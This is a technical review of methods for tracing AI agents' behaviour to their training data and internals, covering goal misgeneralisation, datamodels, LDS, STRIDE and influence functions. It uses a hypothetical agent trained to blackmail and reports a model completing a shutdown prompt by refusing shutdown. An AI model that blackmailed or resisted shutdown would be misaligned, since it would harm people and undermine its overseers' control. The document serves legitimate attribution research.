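# Tracing an AI agent's learned behaviour to its training data and internal features: methods and limits

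## What it means to trace a behaviour to its source

In machine learning, attribution means assigning responsibility for a model's behaviour to something that shaped the model (training examples, a stage of training or a reward) or to a part inside it. Developers most want an attribution when a model does something they did not intend. This report focuses on agents, which are systems that act, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model that can use tools. Much of the research has used chat models, which only answer, so its results may not hold for agents.

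*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

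One possible explanation for the agents' behaviour is the training data, because the coin was at the end of every training level. Another is the network itself, where an internal signal other than "coin" may have driven the choice of actions. A third is the training process, in which running right earned exactly the same reward as seeking the coin, and the learning algorithm produced agents that ran right. All three explanations could be true together, but they need different evidence.

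There is strong evidence that the behaviour comes from the training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level found coins anywhere. How much variety an agent needs seems to depend on the game. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make the region where the cheese could appear quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

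The evidence about the network's internals is more limited. The CoinRun agent has a policy, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. A map of which pixels most affected the estimate marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The map described the critic fairly well but was a poor guide to the agent's actions. It suggested that the agent was heading for the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Because this test changes the game and not the network, it supports "move right" over "move to the wall" without locating either inside the policy.

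Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler to learn than the intended one or that offer more frequent feedback. *CoinRun* (2023) describes something close to a test of the algorithm's role. An agent called ACE, trained on the same kind of levels with a different method, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. But ACE also kept learning, without reward, on the levels with moved coins, so both the algorithm and the data differed.

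### Where a modern model's behaviour can come from

The CoinRun agents learned from reward alone, but a modern language model usually goes through several stages of training. An unwanted behaviour may come from any one of these stages or from a combination.

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents.
- **Mid-training** continues in the same way on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, often rich in code, mathematics or long documents.
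- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate example answers.
- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other; the common form is DPO, direct preference optimisation.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model make its own attempts at a task, scores them, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers reorder and repeat training stages. Game agents can also be trained in stages. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines Video PreTraining (VPT), a Minecraft agent that learned first from 70,000 hours of human play and then from more than 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning.

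Training stages interact, so it is risky to attribute a behaviour only to the last one. In emergent misalignment, for instance, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes broad harmful behaviour that the examples do not contain. In reinforcement learning, each update to the model changes the situations it encounters next, so the model's own behaviour partly determines its training data.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by a model, such as one game or one answer. A *seed* is the random starting number of a training run, and runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently. Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralisation across several seeds. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as the text being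 in French. A *probe* is a direction or simple classifier, computed from activations, that detects a property of this kind or a behaviour.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, the autoencoder was trained on activations from 500 rollouts. It turns each set of activations into 2,048 feature values, keeps the 64 largest, and rebuilds the original activations from those. *Steering* means adding a feature's direction to the activations at some layer to see how behaviour changes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) notes that features vary widely in how useful they are for steering.

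### The three parts of a claim

"The fixed coin made the agent run right" is too loose to check. A checkable claim specifies the unit held responsible, the behaviour measured, and the alternative used for comparison. For the CoinRun result, the unit is the coin's fixed position in training, the behaviour is the share of test levels in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, and the alternative is the same training with the coin placed at random in 2% of levels.

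The alternative is easy to leave out, but *CoinRun* shows why it matters. A standard agent, trained with the coin always at the right, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that it had even partly learned to want coins, because a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50%. As Langosco and colleagues also point out, an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often while crossing the level. The remaining 3.63 points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

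A badly chosen measure of behaviour can also hide an effect. Jucys and colleagues found that total reward often shows only whether a Minecraft agent still functions. They found it more useful to compare the probabilities VPT gave to each action and study individual rollouts when checking whether disabling part of its network had changed its behaviour.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

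An association is the weakest kind of evidence, since it shows only that two things go together. In work presented at the 2024 workshop on Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (abstract at ATTRIB, 2024), Jack Merullo, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yanai Elazar studied when a language model comes to encode a factual relation in a simple, linear form. In two models of six to seven billion parameters, this happened predictably once the two terms of a fact had appeared together about one to two thousand times in the pretraining text; in a smaller model it took 4,400. The pattern was regular enough that they could estimate a term's frequency from the model's internals. It is still a correlation, because frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the variety of sentences in which they appear, and any of those differences might be the cause of the linear encoding.

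An intervention changes one thing and compares the results. Xiangming Gu and co-workers asked why language models put so much attention on the first token even when it carries little meaning. They replaced the usual softmax attention, which forces the attention scores to sum to one, with sigmoid attention, which does not. With this change, models of up to a billion parameters did not show the effect. This is much better evidence that the constraint is responsible, at least at that size.

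In practice, features associated with a behaviour often fail to control it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could do sparse-autoencoder research on their own. Several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably when added to its activations.

Interventions also differ in what they change. Jucys and colleagues changed the scene, fencing in a Minecraft villager in brown clothes so that it stood still under tree leaves. In roughly 30% of episodes, the VPT agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. They concluded that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. The experiment is good evidence that this arrangement causes the attack, but it doesn't show which training videos, or which part of the reinforcement learning, made the agent prone to this mistake.

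A counterfactual about one run is a stronger claim again. Let B(D, s) stand for the measured behaviour of a model trained on data D with seed s, and let D′ be the altered data. The effect of an intervention is a difference of averages over seeds:

E[B(D, s)] − E[B(D′, s)]

The counterfactual for the run that actually took place, with seed s₀, is

B(D, s₀) − B(D′, s₀)

The developers have B(D, s₀), because they trained that model. To get B(D′, s₀), they must train another, and even then the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the removed example, since removing it can change the order of all the others in training. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Neel and Pawelczyk (2025) describe data attribution the same way, as the question of what a model would predict if it had been trained on a different dataset, and they stress how much computation it takes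 to estimate the answer.

Agents add a further source of chance, because a trained model samples its actions. Jucys and colleagues put VPT in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, with the right tool in hand. It chose the tree in one rollout and the ore in the next. When they placed it between two villagers under leaves, it went left in about half of roughly 100 rollouts and right in most of the rest. Training may explain why the odds were near even, but no training example explains why a particular rollout went left. But when VPT stands directly in front of a tree, the probability that it attacks is often above 99.99%, and explaining the average behaviour then practically explains the single case.

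Rare behaviour is harder to trace. VPT once picked up the logs it needed for a crafting table, dropped them, and went to chop trees. Jucys and colleagues had to run over 500 further episodes to see it do this again. A researcher would need thousands of rollouts from each version of the agent to tell whether a change in training had made this behaviour more or less likely.

### The ATTRIB workshops

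Researchers who study these different kinds of attribution have presented together at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, first held there in 2023, brought together specialists in valuing training data, such as Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia, and people who look for circuits inside networks, such as Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy. Four people who later co-wrote *Interpretability in Action* also presented, and the schedule included a panel, *The Future of Attribution in ML (Panel)* (2023).

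For the workshop's second edition, in Vancouver on 14 December 2024, the organisers described the problem on the NeurIPS site as relating behaviour back to factors in the machine-learning pipeline. They gave example questions about training data, model internals and algorithms, asking whether training on code affects reasoning in other domains, which subnetwork of a language model implements addition, and which algorithmic choices really matter when developers align a model to human preferences.

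Of the other two contributed talks, one by Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo dealt with scale and why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In the other, Manuel Quintero and co-workers examined two standard econometric methods for dividing up a difference in outcomes between two populations. They showed that both methods can attribute the difference to a factor that is identical in the two populations. An attribution method can therefore return a confident score for something that made no difference. None of the four talks concerned an agent.

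NeurIPS did not list ATTRIB among its San Diego workshops for December 2025. It accepted a third ATTRIB workshop for 2026, with a narrower subject and the subtitle "Data Attribution and Provenance" (NeurIPS, 2026). The workshop is scheduled for 12 December 2026 in Sydney (NeurIPS's *ATTRIB*, 2026). Research on model parts now has a large venue of its own. According to the proposal for ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the third in that series, over 600 people attended the 2025 edition. Another series, DATA-FM (2026), includes data attribution among data problems for large models generally.

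### One set of techniques

As the venues grew more separate, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods belong together. They compare *feature attribution*, *data attribution* and *component attribution*, which take one output of a model and score every input feature, training example or internal component, respectively. "Feature" in "feature attribution" means a piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, not a direction in activation space. All three kinds of method compute their scores in much the same ways. Zhang later taught the same argument in a NeurIPS tutorial, *Explain AI Models* (Zhang, Lakkaraju and Adebayo, 2025).

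| Technique | Input features | Training data | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image with grey and see how the prediction changes (Occlusion) | Remove an example and retrain (leave-one-out) | Corrupt activations, then restore one component's (causal tracing) |
| Gradients | Compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel (saliency maps) | Estimate the effect of removal without retraining (influence functions) | Estimate the effect of swapping in other activations (attribution patching) |
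| Linear approximation | Fit a weighted sum over which inputs are present (LIME) | Fit a weighted sum over which examples were in the training set (datamodels) | Fit a weighted sum over which components are active (COAR) |

Perturbation is the most direct technique and usually requires the most computation. Leave-one-out needs a new training run for every example, and methods that try to account for interactions between examples involve, in principle, 2ⁿ subsets of a dataset of n examples. Gradients replace many of these experiments with a calculation of how fast an output changes when some quantity changes slightly. Attribution patching, for example, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Linear approximation fits an additive model to the results of a sample of perturbations, then uses it to predict the results of untried combinations. Its accuracy depends on how close the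 effects are to additive.

Because the three fields share techniques, they also share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues list the computation required, scores that change with the random seed, and the difficulty of telling whether a score is right. They cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and co-workers that some gradient maps do no better than random ones. They also consider the objection that the fields have different aims and define "attribution" differently, and reply that a common view would still help each field.

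The objection is stronger than that reply allows. Causal tracing and leave-one-out are both perturbations, but causal tracing leaves the trained weights unchanged, while leave-one-out produces a new model. Finding that a component is essential to a behaviour may not show which data produced that component. The unified view also leaves out the reward and the learning algorithm, which ATTRIB's organisers had counted among the things to explain, so it cannot include the explanation of CoinRun in which the reward was at fault.

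## Retraining without the data

The most direct test of a claim about training data is to train the model again without the data in question and see whether the behaviour changes. Let v(S) stand for the target behaviour after training on a set of examples S, averaged over seeds. If D is the full training set, the *leave-one-out effect* of example i is

v(D) − v(D without i)

A positive number means that the example makes the behaviour more common. This definition doesn't depend on how the network learns, so researchers use retraining to evaluate gradient-based methods such as influence functions, which need less computation. But a leave-one-out effect measures only what happens when one example is missing and all the others remain, which can mislead developers when examples overlap.

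### When either of two documents is enough

Suppose two documents describe the same blackmail scheme, and an agent trained on either will use it. Let v be 1 if the agent blackmails someone and 0 if it does not.

| Documents in the training data | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The developers trained on both documents. If they remove either one and retrain, v stays at 1, so each document's leave-one-out effect is 0. But removing both brings v down to 0. Developers who only removed one document at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had anything to do with the blackmail.

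The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole effect among the examples. Each example's value is the average change in v when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time. With two documents there are only two orders. Whichever comes first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The two values add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both.

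The two documents have Shapley values of 1/2 each whether the agent needs both or only one of them, but the effect of deleting a document differs. If either document is enough to cause the blackmail, deleting one does not reduce it. If the agent needs both, perhaps because one describes the scheme and the other the victim, deleting either stops the blackmail. Leave-one-out effects distinguish the two cases, since they are 0 when either document is enough and 1 when the agent needs both.

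*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value both come from a single curve, g(t). This curve is the average change in v from adding the example of interest when every other example is included with probability t. The leave-one-out effect is g(1), where all the other examples are present, and the Shapley value is the average of g(t) over all t from 0 to 1. For the two interchangeable documents, g(t) = 1 − t, because adding one matters only if the other is absent. With ten interchangeable documents, g(t) = (1 − t)⁹, so the leave-one-out effect of each is still 0 and its Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/10.

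### Datamodels

An exact Shapley value requires computing v for every subset of the training data, which is impossible for any real dataset. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead retrain on a random sample of subsets and fit a simple function to the results. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose one output to explain. They used an image classifier's margin on one test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one.
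2. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
3. Train a new model on each subset and record the output.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the output from a list of which examples were in the subset.

The fitted function is the datamodel:

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 otherwise, and the weight θᵢ is the example's estimated contribution. Ilyas and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because they assume any one prediction depends on relatively few examples. Weights fitted to 300,000 trained models without the penalty predicted results for new subsets less accurately than weights fitted to 10,000 models with it.

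They applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, which was feasible only because each took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test images. On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average real output of 100 networks trained on each half.

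Developers usually want to predict the effect of removing particular examples, which is harder than predicting the effect of training on a random half of the data. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen training images and retrained, and the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.96. They then used datamodels to search for small sets of training images that a correct classification depended on. For about half of 300 test images, the search found a set of 250 or fewer whose removal should make the classifier wrong. They confirmed the result in more than 90% of the 300 cases by retraining without the set. This is strong causal evidence about the average over seeds, though not about any single trained network.

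A linear datamodel still cannot represent the two documents' effect on v correctly. The best linear fit to the four rows of the table is 1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2. It correctly predicts that removing both documents lowers v by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 1/2.

The size of the training subsets affects what a datamodel finds. In one case, Ilyas and colleagues found a group of near-duplicates of a test image when they trained on random tenths of CIFAR-10 but not when they trained on halves. They suggest that smaller subsets reveal effects that come from larger groups of examples. This is plausible because, if any one of five near-duplicates is enough to change the prediction, adding one matters only when the other four are absent. The chance of that is about 66% when each image is included with probability 0.1 and about 6% when the probability is 0.5.

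Heidari and colleagues deal with redundancy by fitting a function that includes products of the z's, compressed to limit the number of parameters. They tested it on an arithmetic task with 24 groups of training examples, in which the model had to learn two rules and any of three groups could teach each rule. After 1,024 of the roughly 16.8 million possible subsets, the linear datamodel had a normalised prediction error of 0.669, compared with 0.071 for the best of their functions. However, they designed this task to have strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a language model to classify news articles, simpler alternatives estimated the groups' contributions better over the full range of sample sizes.

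### The linear datamodeling score

Methods that use less compute also score each training example, and researchers need a way to check those scores. Sung Min Park and co-workers introduced the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) in *TRAK* (2023). To compute it, researchers choose many random subsets of the training data and add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset. They then train a model on each subset and measure its behaviour. The LDS measures how closely the ranking of subsets by total score agrees with their ranking by measured behaviour.

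Suppose a method gives four documents A, B, C and D the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0 for an agent's tendency to blackmail. The retraining results here are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Blackmail rate after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 40% | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 46% | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 20% | 3 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 5% | 4 |

The agreement is the Spearman rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here Σd² = 2 and m = 4, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores average about 0. In practice, researchers use many more subsets and average the score over many test inputs. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

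The LDS became the standard test for good reasons. It checks whether attribution scores predict what happens when the training data change, which is what developers want the scores to do. The same set of retrained models can be used to compare any number of methods. Swapping half the data also usually changes a model much more than removing one example, so the effects are easier to measure.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) depends only on how the subsets are ranked, so a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. It also assumes that the effect of a subset is the sum of its parts' contributions. Heidari and colleagues give a case with four groups of data in which a model succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair of groups has a predicted total of 1/2,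 although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. Identical predictions can't be ranked, so the LDS for these pairs is undefined even though every Shapley value is correct.

### Seed noise and the number of runs

Variation between random seeds can be large enough to hide the effect of changing the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this on three datasets. They trained models on hundreds of random halves of each dataset, with 20 or 40 seeds per half, and divided the variance from the seed by the variance from the choice of half. The typical ratio, λ, was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10 it was 3.43, so the seed accounted for over three times as much variance as the choice of data.

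Noise of this kind lowers the score of every attribution method. If researchers average R seeds per subset,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

On CIFAR-10, a method with perfect predictions would get an LDS of about 0.48 with one seed, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. A low LDS may therefore partly reflect noise in the retrained models, and scores from experiments with different numbers of seeds are hard to compare.

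The problem is worse for single examples, which usually have a much smaller effect than swapping half the data. As a rough rule, if results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, detecting a difference Δ takes about 8(σ/Δ)² training runs with the example and as many without it. If an agent's blackmail rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds and a document raises the rate by half a point, detecting that effect takes about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it.

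For their measurements, Vary and colleagues used 12,000 models trained on CIFAR-10 and 8,000 trained on each of the other datasets. They also found that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the seed variance and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. However, the models in these experiments were small, and repeatedly pretraining a large language model remains impractical even with this reduction.

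### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) also measures many subsets of the training data, but without training a new model for each one. It freezes the trained model and trains a small add-on, called a steering operator, for each subset. The operator reads the model's activations at one layer and adjusts the scores the model gives to each possible next token. It is trained to improve predictions on texts in its subset, leave predictions on other texts unchanged, and have effects that add up across subsets.

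To explain a particular output, they apply each operator and record how much better the model predicts that output, which gives one measurement per subset. They then look for a small number of training examples whose summed contributions within each subset reproduce all the measurements. Each example belongs to a different combination of subsets, so the pattern of measurements can identify it. The mathematics comes from compressive sensing, where the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k) if only k of n examples matter. The largest setting used 1,000 subsets to cover about 11.4 million examples. For k = 50, k log(n/k) is then about 617.

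Dagli and colleagues tested this on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the largest trained on 18.2 billion tokens. They computed the LDS from 256 subsets and 500 test texts. AirRep compares learned representations of texts, LoGRA uses gradients, and GTE is a general-purpose tool for measuring text similarity.

| Method | LDS, 286M | LDS, 537M | LDS, 897M | LDS, 1.38B | Hours |
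|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116.1 (estimated) |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 (estimated) |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every size and was much faster than its closest competitor. But all of these correlations are weak, though seed noise may be part of the reason. At the largest size, STRIDE beat GTE, which uses no information about the model, by only 0.04. On a smaller model after supervised fine-tuning, STRIDE came first on two datasets and AirRep on the other two.

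STRIDE's scores are also further from retraining than Dagli and colleagues suggest. Their procedure trains the operators without any retrained models, although they describe the operators as fitted to the results of real retraining. An operator imitates extra training on a subset, and the LDS is needed to test whether this matches the effect of removing the subset. Because the training objective encourages effects to add up, STRIDE is badly suited to finding two documents that can replace each other.

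In one STRIDE example, OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, completed the prompt "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be shut down, a behaviour that safety researchers care about. The training text that STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. The match may reflect little more than a shared word, and finding out would require retraining the model without that text. STRIDE also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which limits its use for agents.

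### Attribution decay in image generators

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) also avoid retraining, by building a model from parts that can be switched off. They introduced this approach in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). Their *diffusion ensemble* combines many diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each model is trained separately on a different slice of the data, and the ensemble averages their predictions at every step. To remove a training image's influence, they drop every model that trained on it.

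The slices have to overlap so that dropping one image's components doesn't remove any other image altogether. Dai and Gifford give each image its own code of 0s and 1s, with the same number of 1s in every code. A 1 in the third position means that the third component trains on the image. With four components and two 1s per code, there are six codes: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the image with code 1100 means dropping the first two components, and at least one of the remaining two still trains on each of the other five images. The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of components, and twenty components with ten 1s per code would be enough, in principle, for 184,756 images.

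The removal is exact because none of the remaining components was trained on the image. But the result is not quite the model that retraining would have produced, because the dropped components were also trained on many other images.

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed each unit of training data in turn (a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist) and generated the image again from the same random noise. They call the largest change that any removal caused the *counterfactual radius*. Across 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call *attribution decay*. The radius shrank whether they compared pixels or used a model that compares what images depict.

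In one example, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match in the training data was a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the image considerably. When an ensemble was trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one of its images was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely the same. As datasets grow, similarity therefore becomes a worse guide to which training image made a difference.

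Dai and Gifford also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same datasets to check that the ensembles were reasonable image generators. On a standard measure of image quality, the two kinds of model rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles did relatively worse on small datasets, where their images were blurry, and relatively better on large ones. Image quality doesn't show whether attribution decays in conventional models, so they trained a further 1,282 of them, enough to leave out every image in turn from sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the ensemble design did not create the effect, though only at a very small scale.

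The decay is an average trend, and individual outputs can still depend on one image. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which a commercial-scale model produced near-copies of its training images at a rate of about one in a million. They also found the opposite case in an ensemble they trained on pure black-and-white digits, where two outputs can match exactly. No single removal changed any pixel in 14 of its 3,731 outputs.

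### Does "no change" mean "not responsible"?

In *When AI art has no author* (WebWire, 2026), a press release from their laboratory at MIT, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". If this is true of every piece, Dai adds, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

The two-document example is a counterexample to the first step. Removing either document alone leaves the blackmail unchanged, so by this reasoning neither affected it, yet the agent blackmails only because at least one of them was in the training data. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The second step is safer, since the behaviour does not depend on any one document. But the two documents together are clearly responsible for it, so it would be wrong to conclude that nothing in the training data is.

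Dai and Gifford limit their conclusion to single units and accept that attribution to larger groups may still work. They suspect that the decay occurs because large datasets contain the same useful features many times, so no one image is essential. If so, a large training set resembles the two-document example with many more documents. Each of n interchangeable documents has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, while the effect of removing all of them stays at 1.

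One of their control experiments did remove groups. They divided the handwritten digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data however large the training set was, and the radius still shrank. But they assigned images to units at random, so removing one unit would usually have left interchangeable images in the others. A better test of the redundancy explanation would remove similar images together. The datamodel results suggest that such a test could find large effects, since removing 250 well-chosen images out of 50,000 often changed a classifier's answer.

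Choosing which group of training examples to remove can be difficult. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, considers what would happen if developers removed all of David Hockney's work from a training set. The model might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash*, because parodies of the painting and pictures in which it appears would remain. Removing Hockney's own images would then seem to have no effect, even though the parodies exist only because he painted the original.

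## Estimating the effect of removal from gradients

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects from the existing model, without retraining. Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They calculate how fast the model would change if one example counted for slightly less, then extrapolate linearly to full removal.

### Deriving the influence function

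The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the example z. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss J(θ) over those examples.

1. **Reweight one example.** Give z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/N cancels the example's share of the average, which removes it.
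2. **Differentiate the optimum.** At the new best parameters, θ(ε), the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0. (The gradient, ∇, is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter.) Differentiating this equation at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. It follows that dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
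3. **Convert to behaviour.** If f(θ) measures the target behaviour, the chain rule gives

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by −1/N gives the estimated effect of removing z. The gradient of the loss on z shows which way z pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, and the gradient of f converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour.

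A model with one parameter, θ, is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with loss ½(θ − x)² on each number x. The best θ is the mean, 4, and the curvature H is 1. The slope of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. Removing 10 means setting ε to −1/5, so the estimated change in θ is −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all five examples. Without the 10, only four-fifths of the curvature remains, and 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, the size of the true change. With a million examples, the error from removing one would be negligible, but it matters again when developers remove a large group. Suppose they remove both 4 and 10. The estimate for 4 is zero because 4 equals the mean, so the two estimates total −1.2. The true change is −2, because the mean of the remaining 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

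Even a perfect estimate of a leave-one-out effect would still give each of two interchangeable documents a score of 0.

### What the estimates approximate

The derivation holds only if there is a unique best θ* and the model has reached it. Neural networks have many equally good solutions, and developers often stop training early, so H may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*.

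In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined what the repaired formula estimates. They divided the difference between its estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from scratch may reach a different solution from further training of the existing model.
- **Proximity gap:** damping penalises any move away from the existing parameters.
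- **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, a retrained model may change just because it trains for longer.
- **Linearisation error:** the straight line departs from the true curve, as it did with the mean.
- **Solver error:** the software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In every neural network they tried, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that the formula answers a different question fairly accurately. They call the quantity it approximates the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. If θˢ stands for the parameters at the end of training, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

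D(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the trained model. With ε = −1/N, this asks how the trained model would change if it had to do slightly worse on z while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were.

One experiment compared the two targets using five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Twenty random training images were removed one at a time, and the influence estimates were correlated with the actual changes in test loss.

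| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the image | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The match with the PBRF is convincing. The mismatch with retraining is harder to interpret, because with only 20 removals a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance. Differences between random seeds could also hide the effect of a single image.

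Later work has largely adopted the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents it as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF as its benchmark for the effect of removing whole groups of examples.

I think this settles less than it seems to.

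A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but developers who suspect that a document caused blackmail want to know what would have happened if the model had been trained without it. Because the PBRF keeps the model close to its finished state, it may miss most of the effect of a document that changed the course of training early on.

Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining effects, and that retraining mixes the effect of removal with the effect of longer training. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add that leave-one-out retraining is a questionable standard because it is sensitive to randomness and can miss the effects of groups. These are good reasons to remove groups and average over seeds, but weaker reasons to give up on retraining as the test.

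### TracIn, EK-FAC and TRAK

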